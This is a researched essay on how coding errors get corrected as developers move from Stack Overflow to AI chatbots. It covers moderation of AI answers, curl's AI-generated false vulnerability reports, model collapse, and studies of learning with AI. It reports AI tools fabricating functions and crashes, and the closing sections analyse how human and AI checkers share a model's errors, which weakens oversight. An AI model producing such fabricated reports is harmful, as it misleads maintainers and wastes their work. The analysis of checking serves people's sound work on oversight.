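On October 29, 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community responded to the headlines in a post called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the executive argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. Developers now get many answers through AI systems trained on the site's content. The executive adds that they still visit the site to check those answers and report asking more advanced questions. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had already made a similar case in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), saying that "Stack is far from dead".

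Nothing in the extract contradicts the question counts, and the executive is right that they measure only one thing. People can keep reading the site's 24 million questions and 36 million answers without posting more. But the archive can't cover a problem in a library released this year unless someone adds it, and in September people posted about 32 questions a day across all subjects. The claim about advanced questions fits Han and colleagues' finding that the share of such questions has grown, but the number of them has almost certainly fallen a long way.

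The rest of the reply is about the company's other products, including Stack Overflow for Agents, a trial service where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions. Another product, Stack Internal, organizes a company's own knowledge for its employees and AI agents, and human experts check it when necessary. Selling such services could keep the business healthy even if the public site received no new questions. However, programmers outside a company that uses Stack Internal cannot search or correct the answers its experts have checked.

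## How errors are corrected in public records and lost in private chats

As programmers move from public sites to private chats, they also make their corrections there, where other people rarely see them.

### One wrong answer, public and private

Suppose someone writes on Stack Overflow that `list(set(items))` removes duplicates from a Python list and keeps the order. A reader finds that it doesn't reliably keep the order and says so in a comment. Other readers vote the answer down, and one of them edits it to use `dict.fromkeys`. Later readers see working code, and the edit history shows what was wrong with the old version.

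Suppose a chatbot gives the same answer. The user runs the code, notices the fault and complains, and the chatbot supplies the right version. But the conversation does not change the model's weights. Some chatbots keep notes on earlier chats, but only for the same user, so the next person to ask can get the wrong answer again.

Suppose *N* people read the same wrong answer one after another, and each has a chance *s* of noticing the error. In private chats, *N* × (1 − *s*) of them accept the answer on average. On a public page where the first person to notice the error also corrects it, the average is at most (1 − *s*)/*s*, however many people read the page. If *s* is 2% and *N* is 1,000, about 980 people accept the wrong answer in private chats and about 49 on the public page.

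Most people who notice an error don't correct it. If only one in ten of them does, about 424 of the 1,000 readers accept the public answer. If the page has only 50 readers, 47 accept the public answer, almost as many as the 49 who accept the private one. Public correction therefore works best on popular pages, and an error on an obscure page can last for years.

### What companies can learn from chat logs

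The company that runs a chatbot can still learn from the complaint. A user who pastes in an error message, rephrases the question or presses the thumbs-down button gives some evidence that the answer was bad. OpenAI used such ratings as a reward in its 2025 update to GPT-4o. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train models on consumers' chats unless the user had opted out, but by default they did not train on business customers' chats.

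In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) suggest that a company could find its model's weak points by picking out questions from past chats where users seemed dissatisfied, the answer was ambiguous or the model was uncertain. This is part of a proposal and doesn't describe what any company does.

Plausible errors are the hardest to find through user feedback. Users who believe a wrong answer don't complain and may even rate it highly, and those who spot the error may fix it themselves without reporting it. Coding agents leave better evidence because their logs include failed tests.

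Outsiders cannot inspect users' chats with an AI, and there are good reasons not to publish them, since they contain personal details and companies' private code. Fono and colleagues add that a list of questions a model handles badly would expose its failures and possibly trade secrets. Anyone can look up when a Stack Overflow answer changed and who objected to it, but only the company behind a chatbot can find out whether a thousand users reported the same error and whether their reports led to its correction in the next model.

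### How Stack Overflow tried to keep AI answers out

Stack Overflow's 2022 ban on AI-written answers could work only if moderators recognized them. Moderators judged by writing style, posting habits and detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. On May 29, 2023, the company behind Stack Overflow and its sister sites told moderators to stop relying on detectors and, in general, to stop suspending people for AI-written posts.

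Stack Exchange (2023) tested AI detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release. The detectors attributed 32% of them to AI, give or take 6 percentage points. When two detectors had to agree, the rate fell to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

The company also warned that if moderators acted whenever either of two detectors flagged a post, half of the flagged posts could be human-written. This confuses the share of human posts that get flagged, which might be about half, with the share of flagged posts that are human, which also depends on how many posts are AI-written. Suppose one detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 32% of human ones. If moderators run it on a random sample in which 10% of the posts are AI-written, 76% of the flagged posts are human. If they run it only on posts that already look suspicious, 80% of them AI-written, 8% of the flagged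 posts are human. The company's test therefore could not show how often moderators had punished innocent people.

The company was also concerned about bias. It cited research in which detectors misjudged 45% to 80% of texts by people who were not native English speakers. It also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. One reader replied that ChatGPT might be more popular in some countries, which the company's figures cannot rule out.

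Under the new instructions, moderators could act only if a user freely admitted to using AI or left obvious traces in the text, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. They could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, but they then had to judge the quality of those answers, which the ban had made unnecessary.

The company published a shorter version of the instructions the next day but kept the full text private until July. On June 5, volunteer moderators went on strike. They objected that the company had almost completely forbidden them to moderate AI content, and said that false information and plagiarism would spread. A spam detection system run by volunteers was offline during the strike, and spam on the sites rose noticeably.

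The two sides reached an agreement on August 2, and Stack Exchange withdrew the May instructions. Under the interim policy that followed, moderators need one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones, and must explain a decision if the company's staff ask. The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request, because people could use it to disguise AI answers, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing how often the signs appear in answers written without AI.

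In February 2024, Stack Exchange announced that users on all its sites would by default have to cite AI as a source when they posted its output. Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content* left each site to decide whether to allow such posts. Stack Overflow kept its ban, which as of 2025 covered both copying a model's answer and using a model to reword one's own.

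### False bug reports, then real ones

Open-source maintainers had a similar problem with security reports. Daniel Stenberg of the curl project examines one in the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report attributed the vulnerability to a function that did not exist, and included a debugging session and a crash that had never happened. In an earlier post, Stenberg wrote that the team could dismiss most rubbish within minutes, but that a long, good-looking report could take a long time to debunk.

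Stenberg first tried to discourage these reports. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, a form asked people submitting reports whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project then ended its rewards.

The reports have since improved a great deal.

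| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 2025 | Below 5% | Not given |
| 2026, before the November scan | 15–16% (in April) | About 43% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11.1% | 80% |

The end of the rewards cannot fully explain the change, because the number of reports doubled even though curl no longer paid for them. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, but it suggests that better AI tools explain much of the improvement. The earlier flood of false reports may have been less typical, since comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful rise in reports in 2025.

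The last row of the table comes from a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how curl joined and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

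The AI was therefore right that something was wrong with the code 91% of the time, but right that the fault was a vulnerability only 11% of the time. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Still, mistaking an ordinary bug for a vulnerability is a plausible error that takes an expert to correct. Anyone can run a program to see that it crashes, but deciding whether an attacker could exploit the crash requires knowing how people use curl.

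Better reports have not reduced the work. If a project goes from two reports a week to four, and the share that are vulnerabilities rises from 5% to 15%, the number of other reports still rises from 1.9 a week to 3.4. Many of those now describe real bugs, which someone has to fix. Stenberg wrote in his weekly update of October 24, 2026 that curl was receiving about ten reports a day. Pull requests made with AI had also risen steeply, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had written. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time.

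Curl's latest response was to make more of its corrections public. Since October 26, reporters have had to file low- or medium-severity flaws on the project's public page, and only more serious ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help assess reports and check fixes before a release. Attackers can also read the reports, and will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users install the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk because the key maintainers are overloaded.

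### How errors return through training data

Developers train models on text from the web, so wrong answers that people publish can end up in the training data of later models. In the extreme case, each new model learns only from the previous model's output. Shumailov and colleagues studied this case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) and called the result model collapse.

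Rare information disappears first. Suppose each model trains on *M* statements written by its predecessor, and a correct but obscure fact makes up a share *q* of what the predecessor writes. The chance that the fact is missing from the new training data is

(1 − *q*)^*M* ≈ *e*^(−*qM*)

If the fact is expected to appear once in the training data (*qM* = 1), the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 37%. A fact that drops out cannot come back, because no later model is trained on it. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the chance that the fact has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Facts about rarely used options in programming libraries are of this kind. Real models also add errors, which the next model learns as if they were true.

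Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model repeatedly, each time on text generated by the previous version. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

The strongest results depend on each generation of AI text replacing everything before it, but text on the web usually accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they calculated how the error grows over *n* rounds of training:

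- if new data replace the old, the error is proportional to *n*
- if new data join the old, it is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After ten rounds, the error is ten times its first value in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. In experiments with language models, keeping the original data also prevented collapse.

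Total collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep the human text they already have. But old human text doesn't cover a library released this year. If most pages about that library repeat a mistake that a model made, a later model may learn it, even though its general ability is unharmed. Developers can filter their data and reward models for code that passes tests, which should remove some of these errors. Plausible errors are hard to filter out because they look correct, which is also why readers have trouble spotting them.

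Detectors make so many mistakes that it is hard to measure how much of the text on technical sites is AI-written. Suppose a detector that catches 90% of AI posts flags 38% of the posts on a site. If it also wrongly flags 32% of human posts, about 10% of the site's posts are AI-written. But given Stack Exchange's margin of error, the detector could wrongly flag anywhere from 26% to 38% of human posts, which would put the true share of AI posts anywhere from 19% to zero. Estimates of change over time, such as Ibrahim and Zaki's for Reddit, are more reliable if the detector's error rates stay constant.

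### How errors return through search

An error can return much faster when a chatbot searches the web. The software finds pages related to the question and adds their text to the model's input, so a false answer published in the morning can appear in a chatbot's reply that afternoon without the model being retrained.

In September 2023, Ars Technica reported that Google's search engine was answering yes to the query "can you melt eggs". It had taken the answer from Quora, a question-and-answer site, where a language model had written it. A user who saw the claim on both sites might have counted two sources, but Google was only repeating Quora's error. A link to the source would make the error more convincing.

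Errors that an AI picks up from search are also easier to remove than errors it learned in training. Once someone corrects the page, the next search can find the corrected text, but an error from training may last until developers train the model again. Any reader can suggest a correction on Stack Overflow, but only the owner can correct a private blog or a site full of automatically generated articles.

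### Paying for data

AI companies could support public sites by paying for the text they use. Stack Overflow announced deals with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024, without disclosing the prices. The money goes to the company, not to the volunteers who wrote the answers. Pang and colleagues note that the OpenAI deal led to protests over the use of people's data. Some users deleted or defaced their own answers.

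The number of questions kept falling for two years after the deals. The deals may have helped keep the site running, but they gave programmers who already get answers from a chatbot no new reason to post.

Fono and colleagues also argue against letting AI companies pay forums to publish their questions. Volunteers might stop answering if they thought others were profiting from their work, and a forum that depended on an AI company's money might start to serve that company's interests.

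### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow for Agents, which opened as a beta in June 2026, is meant to preserve what coding agents learn. An agent may spend twenty minutes working around a change in a library, but the solution is lost when the session ends (Stack Overflow, 2026).

On the new site, an agent searches for an existing solution before it starts work. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post for its user to approve. Other agents and developers who try the solution then report whether it worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. These reports earn reputation, while posting alone does not. Each agent is linked to a person's Stack Overflow account, so its record affects that person's reputation.

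This brings back several parts of public correction, and a report that code worked in a real project is better evidence than a vote from someone who only read it. But user approval of drafts depends on an instruction to the agent, and a busy user may approve a draft without reading it. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake, so without a good test, ten favorable reports can be little better evidence than one.

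Little is known about the results. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that people were registering agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin, but it does not give the number of agents. PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* says that agents use the site more for notes on what they have learned and for reusable designs than for questions and answers. Neither reports how many posts are correct.

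Many of Stack Overflow's existing users dislike the idea. The announcement on the site's discussion forum had a score of −48 when goncalovelosa wrote *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*. A competitor, Mozilla.ai's *cq exchange*, lets agents store knowledge privately or in a public collection.

### A proposal for models and forums to cooperate

In February 2026, Fono and colleagues proposed that AI companies pass questions their models cannot answer well to forums. In each round, a company would offer a forum a limited number of questions, and the forum would publish the ones it wants. People would answer them in public, giving the company new training material and the forum new activity. Neither side would pay the other or have to reveal how it chooses questions.

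A company gains most from questions that are difficult for its model, while a forum prefers questions that attract readers. Fono and colleagues simulated the exchange with real Stack Exchange questions and three small open models. They measured a question's value to the company by perplexity, which is how unexpected the text is to the model, and its value to the forum by page views. They also estimated what each side could gain if both shared all their information. In the simulation, the company gained 51% to 63% of that amount and the forum 58% to 70%.

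These percentages do not show that models would give better answers. A question can have high perplexity because of odd wording or a long error message, even if the model can answer it correctly. Page views also do not show whether anyone would reply. The simulation involved no volunteers, and a real forum would need enough experts willing to answer questions that a company had selected. The company would also have to remove personal details and private code from users' questions before publishing them, but an expert may need that information to find a bug.

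## What people learn when they learn from AI

Programmers who get their answers from AI also learn from it, and what they learn affects whether they can spot its later errors. They may come to believe something false, such as that Python sets keep insertion order. They may never develop a skill, such as finding bugs, because the AI always does it for them. They may also lose a skill through lack of practice. One page of documentation can correct a false belief, but developing or recovering a skill takes much longer.

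### How many developers learn from AI

In February 2026, Stack Overflow asked almost 900 of its users how they learn. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*, published in March, reports that 64% used AI to learn, compared with 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. Only 1% used AI alone. Most combined it with other sources, such as technical documentation (58%) or Stack Overflow (50%).

OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that AI is popular, helped design the survey. Stack Overflow also has an interest in showing that people still use its site, and it surveyed its own users. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Stack Overflow's much larger annual surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

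Stack Overflow interprets the overlap between sources as a sign that developers check AI's answers. Some probably do, but others may use a chatbot for one question and documentation for another without comparing them. Early-career and mid-career developers were more likely to turn to AI first (36% and 39%) than experienced developers (29%), who have more knowledge for judging its answers.

### Accepting answers without being able to judge them

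No experiment seems to have tracked which false programming claims people come to believe after learning from AI. Jones and colleagues found that an assistant that was always wrong could persuade people about half the time, but they did not test what those people believed weeks later.

A rough calculation shows what such an experiment would need to measure. If a learner reads *N* claims, a share *e* of them are wrong, the learner accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones and later corrects a share *c* of those, the number of false beliefs left is

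*N* × *e* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

If 4% of 1,000 claims are wrong, and *f* and *c* are both one half, ten false beliefs remain. Those ten are unlikely to be a random selection. People will soon discover a false belief that makes programs crash, but one that passes small tests, such as the belief about sets, can last for years.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) describe how people end up accepting answers they cannot judge. They studied 43 students on a third-year software architecture course at the University of Victoria in Canada. Twenty had no experience of web development. The students spent a semester building a web application in teams of four or five, and the course encouraged them to use AI. Eight of the 16 teams took part in focus groups after the project.

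The moderator asked one group what they did when AI gave them information they didn't know how to check. One student would "try to keep going", another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. A student in another group, who was stuck and short of time, tried a second AI model, but it "kept giving similar answers". Both models may have made the same error.

Changing models did work for another student. A database request kept failing because a time was in the wrong format, and the student could not work out why. The first model suggested one wrong fix after another, but the second immediately found the cause. The student now had working code, but had not learned to find that kind of fault without help.

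These students knew that AI could be wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning. Learning more about the tools they were using seems to have helped. One team had accepted whatever the AI wrote until the project "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching tutorials on NestJS, their application's framework, and concluded that AI could not write complete NestJS code by itself. Others asked for small steps they could test one at a time, or edited the AI's plan before it wrote any code. Some said they had time to do this only because the course relaxed its deadlines.

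Focus groups are useful for learning how a problem develops and what reasons people give for their choices. They can also reveal things that a questionnaire misses. In surveys of the same course, nearly all the students said that AI saved time or helped them reach their goals, and those answers gave little hint that some students no longer understood their own code.

But focus groups cannot show how common the problem is or whether AI caused it. Cassee and colleagues left out teams with serious conflicts and did not test what the students knew. The students spoke from memory in front of their teammates. The project was also large and used unfamiliar technology, so some students might have got just as stuck without AI.

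### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

Researchers need to assign AI help at random to find out whether it prevents people from forming a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 developers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Shen was a fellow in an Anthropic research program, and Tamkin works at Anthropic.

The developers all used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them had an AI assistant, and all of them had written instructions and could search the web. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, had access to the developer's code and could write a complete solution when asked.

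Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, they took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points in total, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding how Trio works. Everyone received $150 regardless of their score. The researchers told participants about the quiz in advance, but also to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

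According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the average quiz score was 50% with AI and 67% without it. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though the paper describes this as a 17% reduction. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is only about 15 percentage points.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed both.

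To compare the gap with gaps in other studies, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores vary. Here the result is 0.74, but with only 26 people in each group, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.74 SD means that a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would beat a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 70% of the time.

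The gap was largest on the questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned from their mistakes, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors taught them something about Trio. For example, a programmer has to write `await` before calling certain functions. Without it, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. To get rid of the warning, the programmer has to find out what `await` does. People whose code came from the AI often saw no such warning. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not control how many errors people ran into.

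### How participants used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
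| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

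These results do not show that asking for explanations prevents the harm. The participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or known more to begin with. The groups were also very small, and Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish cause and effect. Testing for that would require an experiment that assigns people at random to different ways of using AI.

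### Criticism and later experiments

The blogger jenniferplusplus makes the most detailed criticism in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, arguing that the two groups' working conditions differed too much for the study to show whether AI impairs learning. The group without AI had to type everything in an unfamiliar editor, apparently without code completion, under a time limit. In a pilot study, people without AI had lost so much time to basic Python syntax that the researchers added hints to the instructions for the main study.

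One would normally expect stress and poor tools to lower quiz scores, but the group without AI scored higher. The criticism is stronger if the poor tools caused extra errors that people learned from. In that case, developers working without AI in their normal editor might learn less than this group did.

jenniferplusplus also points out that the people who kept asking the AI to debug their code took the longest and scored the lowest. Spending time on errors is therefore not enough to produce learning. The result is still compatible with the idea that people learn from errors they solve themselves.

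In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may make up for this by completing more tasks. If the quiz scores measure learning directly, the AI group learned about 75% as much per task, so it would need to complete a third more tasks to catch up. Saving two minutes out of 25 leaves time for less than a tenth more. Current coding agents can save far more time than GPT-4o did in 2025, but they also leave the developer with less to do. Extra tasks also help only if they teach the missing skill, and someone who never debugs will not learn debugging by completing more of them.

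Another weakness is that participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and tested them again two days later. This experiment is not an exact replication of the earlier one, and none seems to exist.

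| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs but remembered less, and they still remembered less two days later. However, some of the questions were about details of the students' own programs, which are hard to remember for someone who didn't write the code, so the test may measure memory of the session more than programming skill. Bergh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI help had no significant effect on what the beginners retained, either immediately or a week later.

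Other evidence is weaker because people chose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Those who asked may have been worse at the puzzles from the start.

### Experiments in which AI improved learning

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Some students broke the rules during this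 test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On a second test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the group allowed to use AI was ahead by 3.9 points, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

The chatbot was GPT-4o, which Shen and Tamkin also used, so the model cannot explain the opposite results. The instructions may have mattered. The undergraduates were there to learn, their pay depended on their performance, and both groups spent about the same time on the subject. The developers received a fixed fee and were told to hurry. The tests also differed. A clear explanation may be enough to answer a factual question about gene editing, but finding a bug takes practice.

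How the students used the chatbot also seems to have mattered. Most used it to explain things, and their advantage on the test largely lasted. The few who had it write their essays handed in much better essays in the first session, but that advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write without AI. As in the Trio experiment, the students chose how to use the chatbot.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average improvement of 0.19 SD. That average covers many subjects and several kinds of AI tool, so it does not show that a programmer who pastes in AI-written code will learn more.

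The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), tested tools that teachers designed for their own classes. It included 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and machine learning. The researchers randomly assigned each class to use the new tools immediately or wait a term. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. Exam scores, nearly all from supervised paper exams, rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students. The confidence intervals run from almost zero to more than 0.5, so the benefit could be small.

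Each instructor built something different, such as a practice tutor or a simulated client to interview, and the trial was too small to compare the designs. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra thought instructors put into their courses.

AI tutors have compared well with human ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the mathematics platform Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had used it solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% of those who had worked only with human tutors. Human tutors praised the questions the AI drafted to make pupils think. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring prepared students equally well for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study.

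### Hints in place of answers

Many of the successful tutors held back the answer at first. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this approach with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam than students who had practiced without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, which largely removed the harm. But students who used it did no better on the exam than those without AI, even though they had solved far more of the practice problems.

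Programming courses have similar tools. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeHelp, which responds to a student's code and error message with hints, and CodeAid, which offers explanations and pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language). These tools hold back the answer to avoid a problem seen with an earlier tool that generated code on request. Many students pasted in the text of the exercise and accepted whatever came back.

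Withholding answers does not always help people learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three ways of learning to program with AI. Learners scored an average of 61.5 after using a plain chatbot, 49.8 after one set up to teach without giving solutions, and 68.0 after a system that combined guidance with a workbench where they could run and repair their own code. Individual scores varied by about 30 points around these averages, so the order could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that a hint is most useful when learners can test it.

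These trials measured whether people could solve problems or pass exams, and none tested whether people had become better at noticing an AI's mistakes. Someone who understands statistics better will probably catch more errors in an AI's analysis, but programmers who know a language well can still accept wrong code.

### Whether programmers lose skills they already have

No study seems to have tested the same programmers' unaided skills before and after years of using AI. The nearest evidence comes from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the records of 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and found that newer users practiced differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with practicing with AI. The change came from new people joining, not from established users changing their habits, so the finding is about how people form skills and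 isn't evidence that experienced programmers have lost any.

A study of doctors offers a more direct comparison, though from a distant field. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four centers in Poland. The centers had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

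The doctors may have become less watchful when the AI wasn't there. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. The doctors' workload also changed, and nobody knows whether their detection rate later recovered. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from working out why a program fails, because a programmer has time to stop, run the code and look something up.

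Using AI can also improve the skills of experienced people. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better work without AI after using an AI drafting assistant. Junior lawyers showed no improvement, perhaps because they knew too little to learn from the drafts.

AI companies have enormous records of how programmers use their tools, but Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records cannot show whether someone who completed a task with AI could now do it alone. Fan proposes linking the records of people who agree to take part with regular tests of what they can do without AI, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Finding enough programmers may be difficult. METR's second productivity trial ran into trouble because many developers were unwilling to give up AI even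 for single tasks.

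## What this means for people who must check AI systems

Code reviewers, outside auditors, safety researchers and companies' own staff all check AI systems, and many of them now learn about their subject by asking an AI. The worry about this runs as follows:

1. To catch an AI's mistake, a checker needs knowledge that does not depend on that AI.
2. Checkers increasingly get their knowledge from AI.
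3. Mistakes in AI answers are hard to notice, so checkers come to believe some of them.
4. Checkers therefore share some of the errors they are supposed to catch.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is too strong. A programmer who learned Python entirely from a chatbot can still catch its mistakes on any point the chatbot once explained correctly. Someone who wrongly believes that sets keep their order can discover the error by running the code on 3, 1, 3, 2. Someone who gets two contradictory answers knows that at least one is wrong. The premise holds when the checker shares the AI's false belief and nothing else in the work contradicts it.

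The best evidence for the second premise concerns programmers in general. In Stack Overflow's survey of February 2026, most used AI to learn, but hardly anyone used it as their only source. Auditors and safety evaluators may depend on AI more than programmers do, or less, and no one seems to have surveyed them. Reading other sources helps only if the checker looks up the point in question.

The third premise has the most support. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted about half of the wrong assertions they saw. But many false beliefs do not last, because they lead to programs that crash. The argument therefore applies mainly to errors that look right, pass small tests, and were learned by the checker from the same source that produced the work.

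### What shared errors do to a check

Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*. The checker shares the error with probability *r*, and so accepts it. A checker who does not share it still misses it with probability *m*. The share of all outputs that are wrong and pass the check is then

*p* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*]

If 5% of answers are wrong (*p*) and the checker misses 30% of the errors they don't share with the AI (*m*), wrong answers that pass the check make up 1.5% of all answers when the checker shares none of the AI's errors, and 3.25% when they share half (*r* = 0.5). More time or better tools can lower *m* but not *r*. With *r* at 0.5, even if the checker caught every other error, 2.5% of all answers would be wrong and still pass.

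A second checker helps much more if their knowledge comes from a different source than the first checker's. The table assumes that checkers have some misses in common and that their other misses are independent.

| Who checks | Wrong outputs that pass |
|---|---|
| One checker who shares no errors | 1.5% |
| One checker who shares half the errors | 3.25% |
| Two checkers who share the same half | 2.7% |
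| One who shares half and one who shares none | 1.0% |

Nobody has measured *r* for people who learned from AI, but it is probably below 0.5. A person shares an error only after asking an AI about that point, getting the wrong answer, believing it and never correcting it. Even if the AI taught the checker the same error every time, a checker who believed half of these errors and later corrected half of those would have an *r* of 0.25, and 2.4% of outputs would pass with an error. If the checker had learned only half of the relevant points from AI, 1.9% of outputs would pass with an error.

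### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors more directly for AI reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is higher than *r* because it excludes questions that the second model gets right. If the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 87% of those shared failures, *r* is about 0.44.

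A majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, getting 84.3% of the questions right compared with 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The weaker models probably pulled the vote down, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions if their errors were independent.

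Earlier models shared errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. Each had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. Some of this agreement arose because the answer key was wrong, so a checker who finds that every model's answer differs from the key should recheck the key.

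*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, which excludes the agreement that comes from both being right. This agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or a basic design. A company that has one of its models review another's work may therefore get less protection than it expects from using two models.

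These tests are multiple-choice, so few wrong answers are possible. Code can go wrong in many more ways, so models should make exactly the same mistake less often, although the models in Churilov's test still produced many of the same nonexistent package names.

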